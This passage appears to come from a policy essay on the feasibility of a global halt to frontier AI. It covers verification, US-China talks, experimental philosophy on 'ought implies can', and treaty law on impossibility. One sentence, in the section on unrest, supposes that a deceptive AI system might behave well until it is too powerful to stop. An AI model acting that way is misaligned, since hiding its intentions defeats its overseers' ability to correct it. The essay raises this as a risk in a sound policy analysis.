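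Another gap has become more serious since the researchers wrote their commentary. They noted that checking that nobody is training a new model is far easier than checking that existing models are not doing forbidden research. In August 2025, they didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing a compulsory wait before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A treaty negotiated now would probably have to control some inference too, which would make verification more expensive and less certain.

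### Research that needs few chips

Better training methods reduce the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability. The draft cites an estimate that this number falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how that would affect the two-year job above if research continued during a halt. The last column uses an invented faster rate for comparison.

| Years of further research | Time on 16 H100s, if the calculations needed fall to a third each year | Time if they fall to a sixth each year |
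|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days |
| 4 | 9 days | 14 hours |

A limit on chips alone would therefore weaken within a few years, so the draft restricts research as well. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention might come with little warning.

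Carlsmith considers research much harder to restrain than access to chips, because it is harder to monitor. As methods improve, any chips that escape control can do more. The draft's answer is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that do similar research. This would probably deter most researchers, who want legal, well-paid jobs. It would be much less effective against a government that employed a few hundred of them in secret.

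Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, no treaty could recall the copies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had public weights. A treaty could still prevent large amounts of further training on these models, because that takes many chips.

The narrow gap between developers also limits how long a partial halt would be useful. The researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. By some measures, certain Chinese models are already as capable as American ones, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). These estimates suggest that a halt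 by a small coalition would be useful only for a limited time, but they do not show that a global halt would fail, because every developer would have stopped.

The draft's halt could last for decades. The researchers think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but not enough. They expect leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret foreign project and abandoning the agreement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was also meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left in 2019, saying Russia had broken it.

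Ending the halt safely could be as hard as starting it. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", stopping progress, from "green-lighting", approving further steps once they are safe enough. An international body would have to evaluate new systems before approving them, and he doubts it could easily do so without the participating countries seeing each other's algorithms. Governments could agree to stop first and design the approval process later, but they would need that process quickly if the halt began to fail.

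### Washington and Beijing

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his call for a slowdown, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that a deal between America and China would not be hard. "This is like a one-page document," he said, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Neither government welcomed the idea of a slowdown. President Trump said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

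The Chinese response is weaker evidence that a halt is out of reach than it seems, because Amodei's essay also asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and Global Times objected mainly to these "containment provisions". Lizzi C. Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Beijing might react differently to equal limits on both countries, but its leaders would still have to believe that the danger was real and that the United States would comply.

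Trump's response matters at least as much, since on Lawford-Smith's account the American government can cite China's reluctance as an obstacle to a halt but can't cite its own desire to stay ahead.

John Strand, who runs a cybersecurity firm, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that restrictions will struggle to hold until both countries and the major developers are "sitting at the same table". He pointed out that nuclear rivals eventually started talking about limits once they took the consequences seriously. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

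Diplomacy moved faster than some observers expected. America and China had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* was pessimistic about the two countries working together. Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two capitals. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

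In November Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Their fourth meeting of the year is due in Miami in mid-December.

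Several of these steps resemble parts of the draft treaty's first two stages. The incident channel is similar to the secure links between officials, and the agreement on military decisions is similar to a joint renunciation of certain uses. But these steps don't require either government to give up any capability or reveal much about what it is building. The next steps in the draft, such as disclosing the locations of data centres or giving notice of large training runs, would require both. AsiaOne reported that Bessent, on his return from Shenzhen, said American developers had to keep their lead. The recent agreements are good evidence that the two governments can negotiate about AI, but they give little reason to think a halt is close.

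Amodei's forecast that the chance of China joining a pause is "very low" is still reasonable for the near future. He gave no number or date, so "very low" could mean 1% or 15%, and the forecast leaves open whether the chance would be higher after a serious accident.

### Law and opinion at home

Even if the two presidents agreed, each government would have to stop its own companies. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more pessimistic about international restraint.

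American law has useful precedents for controlling chips. The draft's commentary cites the legislation Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and its amendment of the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. The government can also take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation, but it would rarely need to, since owners of large data centres could keep their chips and accept inspections.

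Restricting research is legally riskier. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. American courts have never settled whether this rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against The Progressive, a magazine that wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. AI researchers discuss their methods far more openly, and a similar ban would affect many more people.

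Public opinion probably isn't the main obstacle in America, given the majority support in the polling that Roussel and colleagues cite. But it is easy to support a ban in a poll, when nothing is at stake. As the draft acknowledges, a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets and delay useful applications. Support could fall once voters felt these effects.

### Which obstacles are hard constraints

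Very few of these obstacles are hard constraints. A treaty can't return the world to an earlier level of AI, because nobody can recall published weights or make researchers forget what they know. But a halt only has to stop developers from building more capable systems.

Other obstacles are temporary. Secure self-reporting chips don't exist yet, so nobody can install them, and no group of governments could move thousands of clusters into monitored sites by tomorrow. A fully verified global halt is therefore strictly impossible this month. But the leading companies could still switch off their largest training runs by then, and governments could order them to, while inspectors began work.

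The remaining obstacles are soft: distrust between governments, commercial pressure, the cost of inspections, and laws that legislatures or courts can change. No single company can now bring about a global halt, and no one can bring about a fully verified halt within weeks. But the premise that no actor can bring about a halt is much harder to defend if the United States and China act together over several years.

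Delay could turn a soft constraint into a hard one. If training methods improve until ordinary home computers can produce dangerous systems, inspecting data centres won't be enough to enforce a halt. The draft says it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and argues that it would be wrong to try. Governments that wait for better verification technology may have more to verify by the time they get it, so a dynamic duty to prepare for a halt would have a deadline.

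### Earlier cases of restraint

States have accepted limits on technologies that they were able to build. The commentary to the draft describes several cases:

- The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships.
- The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.
- Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and voluntarily ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.
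- A protocol to a weapons convention prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently.

These cases show that rivals sometimes give up a useful capability. They don't show that an AI halt would work, and the researchers say that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures. Inspectors can't count ideas for better training methods the way they can count battleships. Most of these treaties also didn't require large private companies to abandon their main line of business. The Montreal Protocol comes closer, because it required industries to stop making profitable chemicals.

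The 1963 ban on nuclear tests dealt with poor verification by leaving out underground tests, which were difficult to detect, and banning the rest. Governments could similarly start with a ban on very large training runs and leave research for later. But continuing AI research would make it easier to train a dangerous model in secret, whereas continuing underground tests did not make it easier to conduct a secret test in the atmosphere. A narrower AI treaty would therefore weaken every year, though it might still be worth having.

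The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. People can still call that a success because those four states have not destroyed the world. An AI treaty with the same record would not be a success if a single misaligned superintelligence could destroy the world.

### Brakes, and who would control them

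In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith says the safety of AI development depends on capability restraint, how fast people learn to make new systems safely, and how well they can judge the risks. If safety work needs more time than development allows, development has to slow down, even if AI systems do most of the safety work.

Carlsmith criticises opponents of restraint who admit that humanity might need it to survive. In scenarios where humanity does need it, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a good answer to anyone who treats present political difficulty as a reason not to prepare, though it is a little unfair to someone who thinks that attempting restraint would make other disasters more likely. His own case is strongest for "building the brakes", meaning creating the option to stop if better evidence shows that stopping is necessary. He thinks political will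 could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments would then have real leverage because frontier AI relies on large numbers of chips.

His main worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if an international body also conducts safety research and decides who may build more capable systems. The draft treaty supports this worry, because American and Chinese inspectors could each block a training run in any participating country. The technical body could tighten some limits immediately if it saw a security risk, though only for 30 days without the council's approval. Auditors would work inside private research organisations. The council could also amend the treaty by its own consensus, so two governments could change the obligations of every other member.

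The researchers reply that the present course is worse. They argue that if someone builds an aligned superintelligence under current conditions, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. To reduce the risk of abuse, the researchers would narrow the authorities' powers, make decisions transparent and require several states to agree. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear sites.

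That reply is persuasive if the alternative is an uncontrolled race that ends in a private superintelligence. It is less persuasive if the alternative is pacing by law, which might reduce the same danger without giving two governments control over research worldwide. Existing surveillance is also a poor reason to accept more of it. The treaty could give other states votes on amendments and provide independent courts for researchers and companies. This would slow decisions, which the researchers wanted to avoid because AI changes quickly.

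The danger of concentrated power makes a halt less desirable, and someone who fears a joint American and Chinese authority would fear it more if it worked well. The danger also makes a halt less feasible, because countries without a seat on the authority's council have a reason to stay out. Both problems apply mainly to long halts with a powerful international authority, and much less to a short pause in which a few companies stop their largest training runs.

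### Winning a ban through unrest

Advocates who accept a dynamic duty to make a halt possible still have to decide how to build political support for one. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have suggested that preventing small AI accidents could be counterproductive, because the public may not support a ban until it has seen serious harm. They argue that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

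Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred reject this in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for an uncertain benefit. It might also fail, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive AI system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

They propose to use anger about unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and other labour organisations could unite behind a global ban on frontier AI research. These groups are much larger than the AI safety movement and have more experience organising people. But the strategy requires sudden job losses. If jobs disappear gradually, some workers find new ones, governments calm the rest with concessions, and many of those who lose out blame themselves.

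Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, advocates of a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. They concede that this is "ethically dubious". They also see dangers beyond the harm to workers. Unemployed specialists could misuse AI, authoritarian parties could gain support and make international cooperation less likely, and unrest could raise the risk of war.

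Supporters defend the strategy partly on the grounds that people generally accept job losses from automation. On this view, firms may replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, largely because automation benefits nearly everyone in the long run. This defence fits the strategy badly, because the strategy would hasten job losses to stop the technology, possibly before it had produced the benefits that are supposed to justify those losses. The workers who lost their jobs would be harmed by a policy chosen by people who had opposed helping them.

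The strategy also depends on secrecy. Workers are unlikely to trust allies who tried to make their situation worse, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some advocates would push for faster automation while others built coalitions with labour. They leave open whether the plan could stay secret. If it became public, it would probably discredit the movement for a halt. A plan also treats its intended supporters as tools if they would reject it once they knew about it.

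Helping workers who are already losing their jobs and asking them to support a ban isn't wrong in the same way. It would create less pressure, and governments might satisfy the unions by limiting how employers use AI while developers kept building stronger systems. But a duty to make a halt more feasible doesn't override duties to the people whose support a halt needs.

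## Experiments: do people think impossible duties bind?

Philosophers who accept that "ought" implies "can" often treat the principle as obvious. In *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, Buckwalter collects several such claims and argues that the principle's main support is its supposed fit with how people ordinarily think about duty. If the principle does fit, someone who says that governments ought to stop a race they can't stop is misusing the word "ought".

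Since 2015, several teams have tested this by telling people short stories about someone who can't do what he promised or what the situation calls for, and asking whether he still has a duty to do it. The answers are evidence about people's concept of duty. They can't settle what duties anyone has, because most people could be wrong about that, but they matter to anyone who defends the principle that "ought" implies "can" by calling it obvious.

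### Walter and the airport

Buckwalter and Turri's *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015) reported eight experiments on American online workers, with about 40 people reading each version of a story. In the first experiment, which had 80 participants, Walter has promised to pick up Brown at the airport. In one version, he is in a serious car accident that day and physically can't go. Participants chose among four statements that paired "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able", and 80% of those who read this version chose "obligated but not able". In another version Walter suffers from clinical depression, and 88% chose the equivalent answer. But only 32% of the depression group agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to go, so the car accident is the better test.

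The pattern held across many variations of the story. In one, a lifeguard can save only one of two drowning swimmers because they are too far apart, and 93% of the 41 people who read it said she had a duty to rescue both but was unable to. In a story about a girl drowning in a pond, 88% said that a bystander whose legs were suddenly paralysed ought to save her, and 95% said the same of a bystander paralysed since birth. Another version resembles a target that nobody can meet, because no human being could swim fast enough to reach the girl, and 95% still said the bystander ought to save her.

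People judged blame differently from duty. In the last experiment, 79 people read about Walter's accident. Of those asked about duty, 85% said he was obligated but unable, while 97% of those asked about blame said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that philosophers may have noticed that blame implies ability and mistaken this for the principle that duty implies ability.

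### The same stories in other words

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that participants had simply picked the answer that best summarised the plot. Walter has an obligation and then loses the ability to fulfil it, and "obligated but not able" describes those events in order. Someone could choose that answer while believing that the obligation ended with the accident.

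They tested the idea on 123 people by changing only the wording of the answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated but not able". When the order was reversed ("not able, but obligated"), the figure fell to 47.5%. When the options were "obligated, even if" he is unable and "not obligated, because" he is unable, only 5% said he was obligated.

Another 43 people answered the original question. Those who chose "obligated but not able" were then asked whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident. Of the 31 who also accepted that he was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that. One explained that Walter was obligated "until he became physically unable to do so".

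Kurthy and colleagues then reran four of the 2015 stories with small changes, such as putting Walter in hospital. They made sure participants understood what the character could not do, then asked what they thought of the duty "under these circumstances".

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: has the duty but is unable | Kurthy and colleagues: does not have the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's accident | 80% | 99% |
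| Paralysed playground worker who sees broken glass | 98% ("ought"), 88% ("duty") | 86% |
| Lifeguard and two swimmers | 93% | 79% |
| Drowning girl, sudden paralysis | 88% | 73% |

In the playground story, half of the 86 participants saw answers that left out "because he is unable", a phrase that could suggest the principle to people. Of that half, 84% still said there was no duty, compared with 88% of the rest. Those who did affirm a duty often gave reasons consistent with ought implies can. Many said the person should at least *try*, or call for help, and some thought the bystander's paralysis was just fear, which he ought to overcome.

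Turri counters, in the comments under a 2022 blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that if the wording had confused people about moral obligation, it should have confused them about legal obligation too. In one of the 2015 experiments, 78% said that the paralysed bystander was *morally* obligated to save the girl, but when the question was about *legal* obligation, 74% said he had none. But 61% also said the bystander had no legal obligation when he was a healthy swimmer. Most participants apparently thought the law never required a rescue, so there was no earlier legal duty for them to report.

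The case of the man paralysed since birth is harder to explain. He never had the ability, so participants can't have been describing a duty he had before he lost it. Buckwalter thinks this rules out the timing explanation, and Kurthy and colleagues did not rerun this case. They do suggest that, in the playground worker's case, people may be reporting the duty that normally comes with a role. Participants could similarly have meant that anyone who sees a drowning child ought to help, without considering what the paralysed man himself owed. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. Overall, the evidence favours Kurthy and colleagues where someone loses an ability through bad luck, but it is less clear where the person never had the ability.

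### When the inability is his own fault

An AI developer that blames a missed safety target on a race it helped to start is more like someone who has made himself unable to do what he ought. In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016), Chituc, Henne and colleagues tested that kind of case. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to get there on time. Participants read both and rated their agreement, from −50 to 50, that at 11:45 it was "still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon". When the car broke down, 68% disagreed. When Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed. Henne and colleagues quote one participant who wrote that Adams "won't be ABLE to but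 he still OUGHT to".

A second experiment, with 195 participants, used only a blameless breakdown. Their "ought" ratings correlated with their ratings of blame but not with their ratings of ability. Chituc and colleagues concluded that blame affects these judgements and ability does not. However, the correlation with blame was weak, at 0.24 among those who denied that Adams could arrive in time. Ability ratings also vary little among people who deny the ability, so a correlation with ability would be hard to detect. When Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment in the same way, "ought" ratings correlated with ability (0.32) as well as with blame (0.40).

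People may not have read the word "still" in the question about lunch as ruling out a duty that had already ended, though it seems to. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, describes a follow-up by Michael Hannon in which 70% agreed that the Adams who stayed at home still ought to meet Brown. Asked what they meant, 58% of these said that he ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier. So at most 29% of the whole sample thought he had a duty to do something now impossible.

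Kyle Thompson repeated a version in which Brown deliberately dawdles until he can't reach a cinema by 6:00, and interviewed participants, asking them to think aloud as they answered. Schwitzgebel, who supervised the work, reports in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* (2022) that the ratings matched the earlier results and seemed to contradict the principle that ought implies can. Yet almost 90% of participants turned out to respect the principle. They meant that Brown ought to try, or that he should have left at 5:45.

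Turri doubts that interviews reveal what people meant at first. He thinks "ought" can describe a duty, urge someone to fulfil it or cast blame, and that questioning may push people from one use to another. In his view, describing a duty is the basic use, and it can apply even when the person is unable to fulfil the duty. Thompson answers that he considered whether the interview had changed people's minds, and that participants struggled with the vague question but answered easily once it specified a time. Thompson's explanation seems more natural, but it comes from repeating one experiment, and Turri is right that it can't explain away the results of all the others.

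### What is left of the refutation

Semler and Henne (2019), in *Recent experimental work on "ought" implies "can"*, review this research and find evidence against the claims that "ought" entails "can" by its meaning, as "bachelor" entails "male", and that anyone who says "ought" presupposes "can". Both claims could be false even if people nearly always stop thinking someone has a duty once they learn that the person can't fulfil it. Cohen adds that defenders such as Vranas never said that a truth about meaning had to be obvious, so competent speakers might break the rule without noticing. This protects the principle but gives up its most popular defence. Henne and colleagues fairly reply that philosophers who say they are using a special "ought" of their own should explain what it is and why it should matter to anyone else.

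Larger samples haven't resolved the dispute. In *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi asked 1,070 people about a passenger who keeps a seat on a full train while someone on crutches stands. People tended to agree that the passenger ought to give up the seat even when he was asleep, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 if he was called Alex and 6 if he was "you". Kissinger-Knox and colleagues conclude that people ascribe duties to those who can't fulfil them. But the median rating for whether the sleeping passenger *could* give up the seat was also 5, or "somewhat agree". Most participants apparently didn't regard him as unable, perhaps because someone could wake him. The researchers also deny that their results refute the principle, because a judgement that depends on whether the passenger is "you" or "Alex" is doubtful evidence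 for a philosophical claim.

Almost all the evidence also comes from English speakers. Buckwalter limits his conclusions to them and asks for studies in other cultures. *Excuse Validation*, a cross-cultural study, covers a related habit, in which people who want to excuse a blameless rule-breaker deny that he broke the rule. The habit was about equally common among Americans and Koreans. *Excuse Validation* did not test whether "ought" implies "can", but if people treat duties the same way, some who say Walter has no duty may mean only that he isn't to blame. That would weaken the results of Kurthy and colleagues.

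These experiments have only modest implications for arguments about a halt. Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies ought to halt, and also that they can't, may mean that the companies should have stopped years ago or that they should try harder now. A poll would be more useful if it distinguished the two. Participants consistently judged people more leniently when they were unable to act through no fault of their own than when they had arranged their own inability. People would probably have little sympathy for companies that can't halt because of a race they chose to start, but this is a guess, since the stories are all about one person with one task, not a company or group.

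### Groups that share a target

A global halt depends on how groups behave, which economists have studied in games played for real money. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which students in groups of ten could each pay into a common fund, and everyone in the group lost a large sum if the total fell below a threshold. Before paying, the students proposed a group target and announced what they would give, but neither was binding. When they knew the threshold was 150 units, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed, and students paid far less than they had pledged.

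To see why, suppose each student would lose €15 if the group fell short, and a unit costs €1. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149, a student who gives the last unit spends €1 and saves herself €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more unit reduces the chance of a loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her and €1.50 to the group. She would then lose 85 cents by giving, even though the group would gain, so uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

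Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe, so developers are closer to the second situation. An exact legal limit, like the 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty, doesn't change this by itself, because a government could still reason that one training run slightly over the limit probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

In 2016, Barrett and Dannenberg tested promises again with a game based on "pledge and review", the approach of the Paris climate agreement, in which countries choose their own contributions and others assess them. When players could review one another, groups set higher targets and members pledged more, but the amounts they paid hardly changed. If governments behaved the same way, an ambitious declaration about AI would be poor evidence that anyone would slow development. But the players were students playing for small sums, without voters, rivals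 or inspectors. The 2012 game also tested a difficult target rather than an impossible one, because the groups always had enough money to reach the threshold.

In a study published in Nature in 2014, Oliver Hauser and colleagues had online workers play a game in which each group could use up a resource before later groups got a turn. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If they took more, later groups got nothing. When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the resource, although most of them took a sustainable share. A few greedy players were enough to push the total over the limit. For example, if four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60.

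The result changed when players voted on how much to take. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median. With proposals of 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool survives. Voting restrained the greedy minority and reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did. It failed when it bound only some players, because the rest could still take too much.

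This suggests that a halt binding every capable developer could achieve much more than appeals to the responsible ones, at least if a single defector can ruin the outcome. It doesn't show that a halt is desirable, since the rules of the game already make exhausting the pool bad for later groups. The players also had to accept the result of a vote, whereas a state can refuse to join a treaty.

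## Treaties and legal doctrine: duties that cannot be fulfilled now

Lawyers long ago adopted a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers still debate. The Roman jurist Celsus wrote in the early second century that there is no obligation to do the impossible (*impossibilium nulla obligatio est*). The maxim survives in the Digest, the emperor Justinian's collection of Roman legal writing, and modern tribunals still rely on the idea.

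Courts have rarely let the maxim that no one is bound to do the impossible excuse a party from all liability. In 1951 the High Court of Australia heard a claim against a government commission that had sold two brothers the wreck of an oil tanker, supposedly on a reef off Papua. The tanker did not exist, so the commission could not deliver it. But the commission had promised that the tanker was there, so the court made it pay for the brothers' wasted salvage expedition. A merchant whose goods turn out to be unobtainable is in much the same position.

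The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a different reason for keeping impossible demands out of the law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. One is to demand the impossible, as when Rex cuts the time for answering a royal summons from ten days to ten seconds and makes it a crime to sneeze or faint in his presence. Fuller thought that law exists to guide conduct by rules, and a rule nobody can follow can't do that. A complete failure in any of the eight ways would leave Rex with no legal system, though a single impossible rule in an otherwise decent code would presumably be only a defect.

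Fuller also considered why a lawmaker might demand too much on purpose. A good teacher asks pupils for more than they can manage, to stretch them, and can honestly praise them when they fall short. But when a law demands the impossible, officials must either punish people for failing, which is unjust, or leave violations unpunished, which teaches people to ignore the law. Officials would face this choice under a statute that made each AI company responsible for preventing superintelligence everywhere in the world, but not under one that ordered each company to stop its own training runs, because every company could obey that.

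### How narrow the excuse is

Fuller wrote mainly about rulers and citizens. States write their own treaties, so they have less reason to complain that a treaty's demands are excessive, and they have kept the excuse of impossibility narrow. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which contains the main rules, requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and forbids them to use domestic law to justify a failure to do so. A government that had joined a halt could therefore not excuse a breach by saying that its legislature had refused to pass the necessary law.

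Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state end or leave a treaty on grounds of impossibility only if something indispensable to performing the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If the obstacle is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. The drafters gave the examples of a sunken island, a dried-up river and a ruined dam, but cited no real cases. At the conference that adopted the convention, Mexico proposed widening the article to cover situations such as a state being too short of money to make its payments, but the other states refused.

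A state that can't end a treaty may still have an excuse for breaking it. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works for the United Nations, completed a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, the unwritten law that develops when states act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Article 23 covers force majeure, and its commentary, which the United Nations has published together with later court decisions, sets three conditions:

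1. An irresistible force or an unforeseen event caused the state's act.
2. The force or event was beyond the state's control.
3. It made performance materially impossible.

Pilots driven into foreign airspace by a storm meet these conditions. Greece also met them after the First World War, when a French company asked it to return a lighthouse that it had requisitioned and enemy action had then destroyed. Governments in a political or economic crisis don't meet them, because a crisis makes performance harder but not impossible. In 1912 a tribunal rejected the Ottoman Empire's plea over a debt to Russia because paying was not materially impossible. France made the same plea in 1990, after it brought two agents home early. It had agreed to confine them on a Pacific island for their part in sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*. The tribunal held that the test was "absolute and material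 impossibility" and that an extra burden did not meet it.

By this standard, the soft constraints that hinder a global halt would not excuse a state that had agreed to one. If compliance required an inspection device that did not yet exist, the lack of it would excuse the state only until someone invented the device, and only from the clauses that depended on it. The commission also places the burden of proof on whoever pleads force majeure.

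Vranas holds that a duty ends when the ability to fulfil it ends, but force majeure leaves the treaty in force and excuses non-performance only while the obstacle lasts. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of necessity, a related excuse for states in grave peril. It said the treaty may be "dormant" during the emergency, but the duty to comply revives afterwards. Suspending the duty seems a better model than ending it for a halt that is out of reach this year but might be achievable in five years.

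### When a state has caused its own inability

Treaty law has dealt with a situation like that of Adams, who went to the cinema and could no longer keep his appointment. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build two linked sets of locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, largely because of environmental concerns, and later argued that Article 61 allowed it to end the treaty because the joint project had permanently disappeared. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case of 1997, the International Court of Justice held that if joint operation had become impossible, this was because Hungary had not built its share. The treaty remained in force, and the court told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the project, to negotiate over how to achieve the treaty's aims in the changed situation.

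The two rules differ slightly on self-inflicted inability. Article 61 bars the plea only if the impossibility results from the state's breach of an obligation, while Article 23 bars it if the impossibility is due to the state's conduct, even if that conduct was lawful. For example, Burundi expelled the Libyan managers of a jointly owned company and then pleaded that it was impossible for the Libyan shareholder to help run it. A tribunal rejected the plea in 1991 because Burundi's own decision had created the impossibility.

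But a small contribution does not bar the plea. An earlier draft of Article 23 excluded any state that had "contributed" to the situation, while the final text excludes only states that played a substantial role, and not those that contributed unwittingly while acting in good faith. Suppose two governments had agreed to keep their AI chips in monitored buildings, and one later couldn't find thousands of them. Its plea would fail if it had let companies sell the chips abroad without records, but it would have a much better case if its scientists had years earlier published research that unexpectedly made small hidden clusters dangerous.

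None of these rules helps a state that says it can't comply because a rival won't, a complaint that international law treats as a matter of breach. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, when one party seriously violates a treaty with several members, any other party may suspend its own performance if the violation radically changes every party's position. A halt would clearly qualify, since one defector could gain a decisive lead. Like the temporary pause that Irving proposes, Article 60 lets a state stop first and resume if others cheat. It does not let a state resume merely because it fears that others will cheat, which is the usual excuse in a race.

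### Duties to try

Lawyers can often avoid creating an impossible duty by requiring conduct rather than a result. A courier usually owes a result, so he breaks his contract if the parcel doesn't arrive. A surgeon usually owes conduct, so if she operates with proper skill, she has done what she promised even if the patient dies. In international law, the usual standard for an obligation of conduct is due diligence, which means the effort reasonably expected of a state given its means, its knowledge and the seriousness of the risk.

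The International Court of Justice applied this standard in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica. States that join the Genocide Convention undertake to prevent genocide, and the court held that this duty was "one of conduct and not one of result". A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, and a state with more influence over the killers has a heavier duty. The court found that Serbia had broken the convention because it had strong links with the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing to prevent the massacre.

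The court also said it was irrelevant whether a state could prove that its best efforts would have failed. One reason was that several states, each doing what it could, might together have prevented what none could have prevented alone. This is close to a legal answer to Estlund's case of the surgeons Slice and Patch. A duty to use *reasonable* means would require Slice to call Patch, though not to cut alone.

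A duty of this kind to prevent dangerous AI could therefore bind a government that had no chance of securing a global halt by itself. But Serbia's duty came from a treaty to which it was a party. The judgment shows how a court would handle the excuse "we could not have succeeded alone" once a duty exists. It does not establish such a duty for AI.

Obligations of conduct share a weakness with dynamic duties. A government can appear to comply without making a real effort, and an outsider may find this hard to prove, whereas a missed result is much easier to see.

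### Steps now, the rest later

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 recognizes rights to food, housing, health care and education that many of its parties could not provide to everyone at once. Under Article 2(1), each party therefore undertakes to "take steps", to the maximum of its available resources, toward progressively achieving these rights in full.

It would be easy to interpret this as permission to wait. The committee of experts that monitors the covenant rejected that interpretation in 1990, in its third General Comment, and set out what a poor state owes immediately:

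- It must take deliberate, concrete and targeted steps within a reasonably short time of joining.
- It must move towards the full rights as quickly and effectively as it can, and needs a strong justification for deliberately moving backwards.
- It must meet a minimum core, which includes essential food, basic shelter and primary health care. If it blames a lack of resources for failing to do so, it has to show that it made every effort to put these needs first.

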